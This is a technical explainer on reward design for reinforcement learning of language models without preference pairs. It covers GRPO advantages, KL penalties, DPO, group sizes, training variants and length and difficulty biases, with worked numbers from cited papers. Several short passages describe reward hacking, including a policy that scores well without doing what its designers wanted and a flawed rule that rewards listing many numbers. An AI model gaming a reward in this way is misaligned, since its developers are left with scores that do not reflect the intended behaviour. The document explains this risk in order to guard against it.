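# Reward design for reinforcement learning on language model outputs without preference pairs

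## Training a language model on scores instead of preference pairs

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the continuations its developers want, such as correct solutions, working code or helpful replies.

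The older way to get scores starts with people reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Training uses many thousands of these preference pairs. The newer way uses a rule, a program or another model to score each answer individually, without preference pairs. The two approaches share many techniques.

### The basic training step

The *policy* is the language model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model produces an answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A *rollout* is one answer sampled from the policy during training, including any reasoning or tool calls. The *reward* is the number assigned to a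 rollout. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved during training, which developers can test, compare with other copies or resume training from.

One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample one or more rollouts for each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every rollout.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly, so that rollouts with better-than-expected scores become more probable and the others less.

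The next step samples from the adjusted policy. In symbols, each rollout contributes

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

to the change. The second factor is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make answer $y$ more probable. The first factor is the reward minus a baseline $b$, an estimate of the score to expect on this prompt. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the baseline is their average, 0.25. The correct answer gets a push of +0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25.

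If all four rollouts score the same, every difference from the average is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) designs around this in a small example where a model earns a reward of 1 for leaving a room in time and 0 otherwise. It draws the time limit from 4 to 7 steps because every attempt would have succeeded with the original limit of 20. The paper's title refers to a second limit, which is that training can't directly reinforce an answer the policy never samples, because that answer never earns a reward.

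The training step is simple, but developers repeat it many times. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic problems using only rule-based rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, and training ran for 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million scored answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

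### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Many recipes add a second ingredient. Developers keep a frozen checkpoint, the *reference model*, which is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began, and they charge the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

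The divergence between the policy and the reference is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models are identical. Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalises drift from the reference more heavily.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It holds the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. They also set out what the ideal policy under this objective looks like:

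$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model, but one has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. Under the best policy, the better answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

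The size of the penalty varies a lot, and some projects omit it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), used a coefficient of 0.04. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. According to *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for an open-source training tool, version 0.22 leaves the penalty off by default. The documentation cites several studies in which GRPO worked without it. The escape-the-room experiment had no penalty and no reference model, whereas *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) lists a coefficient of 0.1.

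Part of this spread probably comes from the kind of score used. A learned reward is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, so drift is dangerous. A program that compares a final number with the known result works about as well on unusual text as on ordinary text, so the first reason for a penalty mostly doesn't apply, though the risk of collapse remains. These runs also differ in model, task and reward scale, so we can't tell from their coefficients how much penalty a new run needs.

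### Two routes that start from preference pairs

An example prompt is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 7?" The correct number is 14. Answer A is "14, because 7 × 14 = 98 and the next multiple is 105," and Answer B is "About 15."

The first route fits a *reward model* to people's choices and then optimises the policy against it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this route to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for ordinary supervised training. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs each time. For our prompt, a contractor would place A above B. The reward model takes in a prompt and one answer and puts out a single number, and its training minimises

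$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 to 88%. Only gaps matter. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward model's number has no fixed meaning in the way that "1 for correct" does.

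Ouyang and colleagues then trained the language model on the reward model's scores using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO clips the training objective to discourage large changes in any one update, and it gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the reward. The 31,000 prompts used in this last stage had no human labels, so human judgement came only through the reward model. That judgement was noisy, as labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy.

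Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the second route, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the ideal policy around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this difference into the reward-model loss above, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, lets the policy learn from the pairs through what is effectively classification. Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss still includes the reference model and $\beta$.

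DPO in this form trains on a fixed set of answers and never samples from the policy during training. This saves a good deal of computing, but the answers become less representative of the policy as it changes, and *BiasGRPO* (2026) argues that DPO gets a weaker signal because the policy doesn't generate the text it trains on. *DeepSeekMath* contains a cleaner test of fresh sampling, though not of DPO itself. DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers only, once with answers sampled in advance from the starting model and once with answers sampled from the current one. The two versions performed similarly early on, but the one trained on fresh answers later did clearly better. The scoring rule was the same in both, so fresh sampling is the likely cause, at least for this model on the two mathematics benchmarks tested.

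For the prompt about multiples of 7, the routes need the following data.

| Route | What people or programs must supply | Whose answers the policy learns from | What sets the direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then PPO | The prompt, answers A and B, and the label "A is better"; later, prompts alone | The policy's own fresh answers | The reward model's score |
| DPO | The prompt, answers A and B, and the label "A is better" | The stored answers A and B | The label on the pair |
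| Scores from a rule | The prompt and the result, 14 | The policy's own fresh answers | 1 if the final number is 14, otherwise 0 |

### What "preference-free" means

Training is *preference-free* when it scores each answer separately and so needs no labelled pairs. The rule in the last row can score "About 15" without reference to answer A. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between training with verifiable rewards, which uses only a number for each sampled answer, and training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

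GRPO still compares answers, by sampling a group of rollouts for one prompt and measuring each score against the group's average, which replaces PPO's value function as the baseline. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that with a group of two, the update depends only on which answer scored higher, as with a preference pair, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same update as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. Unlike in DPO, the ordering comes from two separate scores rather than from a labeller.

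Preference-free training can still rely on human judgement, and using GRPO does not make training preference-free. *DeepSeekMath* splits every training method into a source of data, a reward function and an algorithm that turns rewards into updates. GRPO is only the algorithm, and it accepts any number as a reward. For example, Hugging Face demonstrates its GRPO trainer with a reward that counts the different letters in an answer.

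GRPO first used scores from a learned reward model. That model was trained on labels from a rule that checked whether answers were correct, so the labels did not depend on human preferences. In its comparison of training methods, the paper that introduced GRPO also describes a form of DPO in which a correctness rule sorts answers into pairs. This method needs labelled pairs, so it is not preference-free, even though nobody expresses a preference.

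DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with GRPO, but only R1-Zero's training used no preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, for R1's later stages, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs to score helpfulness. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled each pair by judging it four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear gap. A separate safety model learned from single answers marked "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without doing what the designers wanted.

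Preferences can also enter training indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes using human preferences to train a model that writes rubrics, the lists of criteria by which another model scores an answer. A policy can then train only on the resulting scores, even though preference pairs shaped the criteria. Such a run could be called preference-free if only the policy's own training data counts, but strictly speaking it is not.

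### Where human choices remain

Training on scores instead of preference pairs moves human judgement into the design of the score. Someone has to decide which properties earn reward, how much each one counts and what does the grading, because the mathematics of the update doesn't determine these choices. For long research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combined a rubric score with terms for format, citation quality and tool use. It treated the rubric as the main signal, so gave it the largest weight, and used a language model to grade each criterion from 0 to 4. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language because readers prefer it, even though its tests showed a slight loss in performance.

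The task also limits the choice of reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a program that returns 0 or 1 works well for mathematics and code but doesn't extend to open-ended writing. A letter of condolence, for example, has no known result for a program to check it against. The paper adds that replacing the program with a learned reward model makes reward hacking possible again.

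A contractor who mislabels a pair adds one bad example among tens of thousands, but a mistake in a scoring rule affects every rollout that triggers it. If the rule for our prompt looked for "14" anywhere in the text, an answer that listed every number from 10 to 20 would earn full marks. A person comparing that list with answer A would almost certainly reject it, but the rule would reward it every time, and each training step that did so would make the model more likely to produce it again.

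## How group-relative policy optimisation turns scores into an update

GRPO does without PPO's value function, which is typically a network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for this: the network uses a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO uses the computation to sample more answers instead.

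### From scores to advantages

The policy samples $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the prompt $x$, and a rule or grader gives each one a score $r_i$. The *advantage* of an answer is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The numbers below use the population standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which makes the advantages slightly smaller but doesn't change their relative sizes.

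The earlier group of four answers had scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These four values average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer therefore gets $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
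|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The last row would require dividing zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so one success among many failures gets a large positive advantage. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single correct answer in a group of 16 gets 3.87. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, it gets 7.94, even if it was a lucky guess.

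Graded scores work the same way. If a judge gives four answers 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two middle answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient, whatever level of quality a score of 0.6 is meant to represent.

GRPO then applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. If a correct solution contains a false step that doesn't affect the final answer, the tokens of that step also get 1.73. DeepSeek's researchers also tried a version in which a model scores each reasoning step. They normalised the step scores across the whole group and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. That version needs a grader that can judge unfinished work, which a program that checks the final answer can't do.

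### The full objective

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}\Big)$$

where

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad d_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1$$

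The symbols are:

- $\mathbb{E}$, the average over prompts and over the groups that the policy samples for them.
- $J_i$, the contribution of answer $i$, which is an average over its tokens.
- $|y_i|$, the number of tokens in answer $i$; $y_{i,t}$, its token number $t$; and $y_{i,<t}$, the tokens before that one.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, a frozen copy of the policy that generated the answers.
- $\rho_{i,t}$, the probability ratio, which compares a token's probability now with its probability at the time of sampling.
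- $\varepsilon$, the clipping range, often 0.2. The function "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range.
- $d_{i,t}$, an estimate at a single token of the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$, the weight of that penalty.

Clipping matters when a developer makes several updates from one batch of answers. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts at each step and then makes 16 updates. By the last update, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers. Suppose a token in a correct answer had probability 0.10 at sampling. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat, so the batch provides no further incentive to raise it. For a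 token in a wrong answer with the same initial probability, the objective is flat below 0.08.

The minimum in the formula keeps clipping from removing the gradient when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. If other updates have lowered the probability of the correct answer's token from 0.10 to 0.07, its ratio is 0.7, and the unclipped product, $0.7 \times 1.73 = 1.21$, is smaller than the clipped one, $0.8 \times 1.73 = 1.38$. The objective therefore uses the unclipped product, whose gradient still raises the token's probability.

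On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped. Each token of answer $i$ is weighted by $A_i$ divided by the answer's length, as in the basic training step. *DeepSeekMath* used only one update per batch, and Hugging Face's trainer defaults to one, so clipping has no effect in such runs.

The penalty $d_{i,t}$ is zero when the policy and the reference give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if the policy gives the token twice the reference's probability and 0.31 if the policy gives it half. PPO recipes commonly subtract the KL penalty from the reward, but GRPO subtracts it from the objective, so the advantages depend only on the scores.

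Dividing by $|y_i|$ gives each answer the same total weight whatever its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this has side effects on how long the answers become. Code called GRPO may omit this division, as Hugging Face's trainer does by default.

### Shifting or rescaling the reward changes nothing

Suppose a developer multiplies every score by a positive number $a$ and adds a constant $c$. The group's mean $m$ becomes $am + c$ and its standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, so

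$$\frac{(a r_i + c) - (a m + c)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s} = A_i$$

*DAPO* assigns a reward of +1 to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one. Rewards of 1 and 0, or 100 and 50, would give the same advantages and so train the policy identically.

GRPO normalises rewards separately within each prompt's group, so scaling up all the rewards does not speed up learning. A developer who wants larger steps has to change the learning rate. For the same reason, giving a reward of 5 for solving a hard problem and 1 for solving an easy one does not make training concentrate on the hard one. To get that effect, the developer can show the policy hard problems more often or apply a weight after the normalisation.

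GRPO also changes how the effect of the KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward. In the usual theory, the ideal policy is $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, so multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10. Under GRPO, multiplying the reward by 10 has no effect, because the normalisation removes the factor of 10 before the penalty is applied. The value of $\beta$ therefore sets the strength of the penalty relative to the advantages, which are typically around 1 in size, rather than relative to the reward.

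This invariance has two limits. It holds only when the whole reward is scaled, so doubling one term in a sum does change the update. The small constant in the denominator also matters if the scores are tiny. With a constant of 0.0001 and a reward of 0.0001 for the single correct answer in four, the advantage is 0.52 rather than 1.73.

More worryingly, GRPO magnifies small differences in score. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If four answers are equally good and a judge's scores differ only through noise, the policy still gets a full-sized update in a random direction. If the extra 0.01 comes from the judge slightly favouring longer answers, the update favours length, and the longest answer gets an advantage of 1.73. Hugging Face's trainer has an option that reduces this problem by taking the mean from the group but the standard deviation from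 the whole batch. A group with a spread of 0.01 then gets small advantages as long as other groups in the batch have a larger spread.

Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, the model can learn only from score differences within a group. If all four answers earn a bonus for correct formatting, the bonus raises each score and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels out. An answer with a score of 0.8 gets −1.73 if the other three have 0.9. If all four answers are poor, the least poor one still becomes more likely. A developer can't use the scores to mark every answer as inadequate, except by giving them all the same score, and then the scores have no effect.

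### Groups without a learning signal

A group teaches nothing when all its scores are equal. With scores of 0 and 1, and a probability $p$ that a sampled answer is correct (the *pass rate*), the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a prompt with a pass rate of one half, the chance that all the answers in a group of four are correct or all are incorrect is 12.5%. With a pass rate of 90%, that chance is 66% in a group of four and 19% in a group of 16. It is higher for very hard prompts. With a pass rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, as do 53% of groups of 64.

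As the policy improved in the training runs behind *DAPO*, it answered more and more prompts correctly every time. Fewer prompts in each batch therefore contributed to the update, and it became noisier. *DAPO* addresses this with *dynamic sampling*, which samples more prompts than the batch needs, discards those whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full.

The recipe's techniques were added one at a time to plain GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 30% for plain GRPO and 42% after four additions. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest single gain, though adding the techniques in a different order might have changed how much each one contributed. The extra sampling took less time than one might expect, because a few very long answers tend to determine how long each round of generation takes. The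 run with dynamic sampling also reached the same accuracy sooner than the run without it.

The test for discarding a group matters if the reward has more than one term. *DAPO* subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers longer than 16,384 tokens. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are correct but one is too long, for scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. Plain GRPO would give the long answer an advantage of −1.73. *DAPO* discards the group because it checks only correctness, so the policy never learns brevity from prompts it has already solved. The documentation for *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, part of an NVIDIA training library, describes a version that selects prompts whose scores have a nonzero standard deviation, which would keep this group. Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of samples in groups where every score is the same, which is worth watching in any run.

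Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, go further and also discard prompts that are merely very easy or very hard. They measure how much there is to learn from a prompt by how far the ideal policy lies from the starting one, and they claim that this distance is at least

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

which is zero at pass rates of 0 and 1 and largest at one half. The claim about the extremes is right, but the bound itself doesn't hold in general. Their own exact expression for the distance is $\log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}) - p/\beta$. At $p = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1$ it gives 0.120, just under the supposed minimum of 0.125, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 4.3 against a supposed minimum of 12.5. The formula is a good approximation only when $\beta$ is large. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a prompt with a pass rate of 10% has a greater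 distance (6.7) than one with a pass rate of 50%, so the theory doesn't establish that medium difficulty is best.

Their experiments support the filter better than the theory does. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt, and kept only prompts whose pass rate in the sampled group fell in a middle band. Averaged over five benchmarks, the filter raised the smaller model's score by 4.2 points, from 26.3 with plain GRPO, and the larger model's by 4.5 points. It also overtook plain GRPO with less than half as many updates. However, a filtered run samples extra answers to fill each batch, so the number of updates understates the computation it needs.

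### The update as an average over pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite GRPO's update in a form that makes its dependence on differences explicit. They start with a simplified version that has no division by the standard deviation, no clipping and no KL penalty. For one prompt, the gradient (the direction in which the update moves the parameters) is then, up to a constant factor,

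$$\hat{g} = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

This is an average over all pairs of answers in the group. Each pair raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to the gap between their scores, so tied pairs contribute nothing. A group of four answers has six pairs. Three of them have a gap if the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, four if the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and none if every score is 1.

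Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and they have known how its errors behave since the 1940s. Zhou and colleagues use that theory to compare GRPO with an ideal method that knows the policy's true expected score on every prompt and uses it as the baseline. With $B$ prompts per step and $G$ answers to each, they bound the error in terms of

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2}$$

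Here $c_1$ reflects how much the right update differs from prompt to prompt, $c_2$ reflects the noise that even the ideal method would have, and $c_3$ reflects what GRPO adds by estimating the baseline from a handful of answers. That contribution shrinks with the square of the group size. In a test on 500 arithmetic questions with a half-billion-parameter model, GRPO's error was already close to the ideal method's with groups of 8, and the two were almost indistinguishable with groups of 32 or 64.

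The formula also addresses how large a group should be. Suppose a developer can afford $N$ answers per step, so that $B = N/G$. The error terms become $(c_1 G + c_2 + c_3/G)/N$, which is smallest at

$$G^* = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

For a fixed budget $N$, larger groups give a better baseline but leave room for fewer prompts. The best group size does not depend on $N$, so it should vary with the model and the data but not with the available compute. If the prompts differ widely, $c_1$ is large and smaller groups are better.

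The training results are consistent with this but too noisy to confirm it. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers per step and group sizes from 4 to 128. A group size of 32 performed best at every checkpoint after the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, even with five runs per setting. On MATH, a harder set, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. The best group size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest, which is not what the theory predicts. They attribute this to the theory ignoring the limited supply of prompts. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, because all six group sizes finished within one percentage point of each other at the largest budget.

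Another experiment suggests that much smaller groups work better. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training with groups of four throughout gave significantly better final results than training with groups of 16 (for a 1.5-billion-parameter model) or 8 (for a 3-billion-parameter one). The larger groups' only benefit was more stable training at the start. However, the runs differed in length because the researchers stopped each large-group run once its training reward began to fall.

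For very hard prompts, splitting a fixed number of answers across several prompts produces more usable groups on average than putting them all in one large group. At a pass rate of 1%, one group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing a correct answer, while four groups of 16, each for a different prompt, produce 0.59 usable groups on average. A large group makes sense for a hard prompt when there are few others like it.

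### How related methods treat the same scores

Several methods keep the group but convert its scores into advantages differently. For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, they give the following advantages.

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Effect of multiplying all scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | None |
| DAPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | None |
| GSPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | None |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 | Advantages 10 times as large |
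| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 | Advantages 10 times as large |

RLOO subtracts the average score of the *other* answers in the group from each answer's score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation credits it to Arash Ahmadian and colleagues, who proposed it for learning from human feedback. In a group with one correct answer scored 1 and three wrong answers scored 0, the others average 0 for the correct answer, so it gets 1. For each wrong answer the others average 1/3, so it gets −1/3. These values equal the differences from the group mean multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3.

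Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, uses the plain differences between each score and the group mean. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that division gives some prompts more weight than others depending on their difficulty, and it also drops the division by answer length. For scores of 0 and 1, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that its expected update is $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of the pass rate. Dr. GRPO therefore raises the average pass rate directly, but its steps are slightly too short because each answer's own score is part of its baseline. RLOO's factor of $G/(G-1)$ corrects the step size.

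Such a uniform factor matters little in practice, because common optimisers such as AdamW mostly cancel it by dividing each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The reward's scale does matter for Dr. GRPO and RLOO if there is a KL penalty, because a reward 10 times as large makes the penalty 10 times weaker relative to the reward. When a developer switches from GRPO to either method, $\beta$ regains its usual meaning, and the developer has to choose the reward's scale carefully.

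DAPO keeps GRPO's advantages but replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It also averages over all tokens in the group's answers, so a long answer has more influence than a short one, and it has no KL penalty. It clips the ratio of new to old token probability at 0.8 and 1.28, where the usual upper limit is 1.2. With the usual limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The higher limit lets a good score raise the probability of unusual wording somewhat more.

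GSPO keeps the advantages too, and changes the unit to which clipping applies. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that since the reward belongs to the whole answer, the ratio should as well. They replace the separate token ratios with one per answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. This mean moves very little, so GSPO clips it at 0.9997 and 1.0004. That still lets an answer of 1,000 tokens become about 49% more probable, since $1.0004^{1000} \approx 1.49$. Because all of an answer's tokens share one ratio, the score counts equally for all of them or, if that ratio is clipped, for none. In its developers' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster.

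Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LamPO*, criticise group-relative methods for reducing a group to a mean and a standard deviation, which they say throws away information about which answers beat which. Their method sums the score gaps between pairs of answers, weighting each gap by how probable the two answers are under the policy. The criticism is partly mistaken, since the formula from Zhou, Ye and colleagues shows that subtracting the mean already amounts to comparing all pairs. With equal weights, LamPO's advantages are RLOO's times a constant. LamPO's additions are the weights and an extra reward for overlap with a reference solution. Without that extra reward, it beat GRPO by 45.3 to 42.1 on AIME 2024 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but on MATH-500 it scored 89.2 to GRPO's 89.3.

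Few independent studies compare these choices, and the differences they report are small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed GRPO's normalisation one piece at a time, training a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO was the only variant to beat the standard run on both seeds, with accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% against 52.6%. Its average lead is about 1 point, but its two seeds differ by 1.5 points, so chance could explain the result. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* found that dividing by the standard deviation generally led to worse final results on Countdown.

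## Biases that come from the update rule and not from the reward

The update rule can affect more than accuracy. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final number and 0 for everything else. This reward doesn't depend on the answer's length or give some prompts more weight than others. But GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, and each score difference by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues showed that both divisions affect what the policy learns.

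### Length bias

Suppose the update rule divides an answer's advantage equally among its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training pushes the short answer down ten times as hard per token, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Short correct answers gain the most, because an advantage of +1 gives each token +0.01 in the 100-token answer and +0.001 in the 1,000-token one.

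These two effects can cancel. Suppose a group has one short and one long correct answer, and one short and one long wrong answer, with the same lengths as before. Their effective scores are +0.01, +0.001, −0.01 and −0.001, in that order. The scores sum to zero at each length, so neither short nor long answers gain overall, even though correct answers get shorter and wrong ones longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally, and that it matters more in GSPO. Dividing by length is therefore a clear reason to expect the length gap between wrong and correct answers to widen, but a weaker reason to expect longer answers overall.

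Switching to PPO doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divided by answer length, although PPO's own formula doesn't. They suspect the habit came from pre-training, where developers pack text into fixed-length blocks and dividing by that length is harmless.

### Difficulty bias

If one of eight answers to a prompt is correct, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.33, and if four are correct, it is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the score differences by about 3 in the first case and by 2 in the second. Score differences on very easy prompts are multiplied by as much as those on very hard ones, since seven correct answers also give a standard deviation of about 0.33.

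This doesn't mean that hard prompts dominate training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the whole update for one prompt when scores are 0 or 1. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, it is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that makes the correct answers more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. Without the division, $\sigma^2$ replaces $\sigma$. The prompt with one correct answer in eight therefore gets 66% of the weight of the evenly split prompt under GRPO, and 44% without the division. It counts for less either way.

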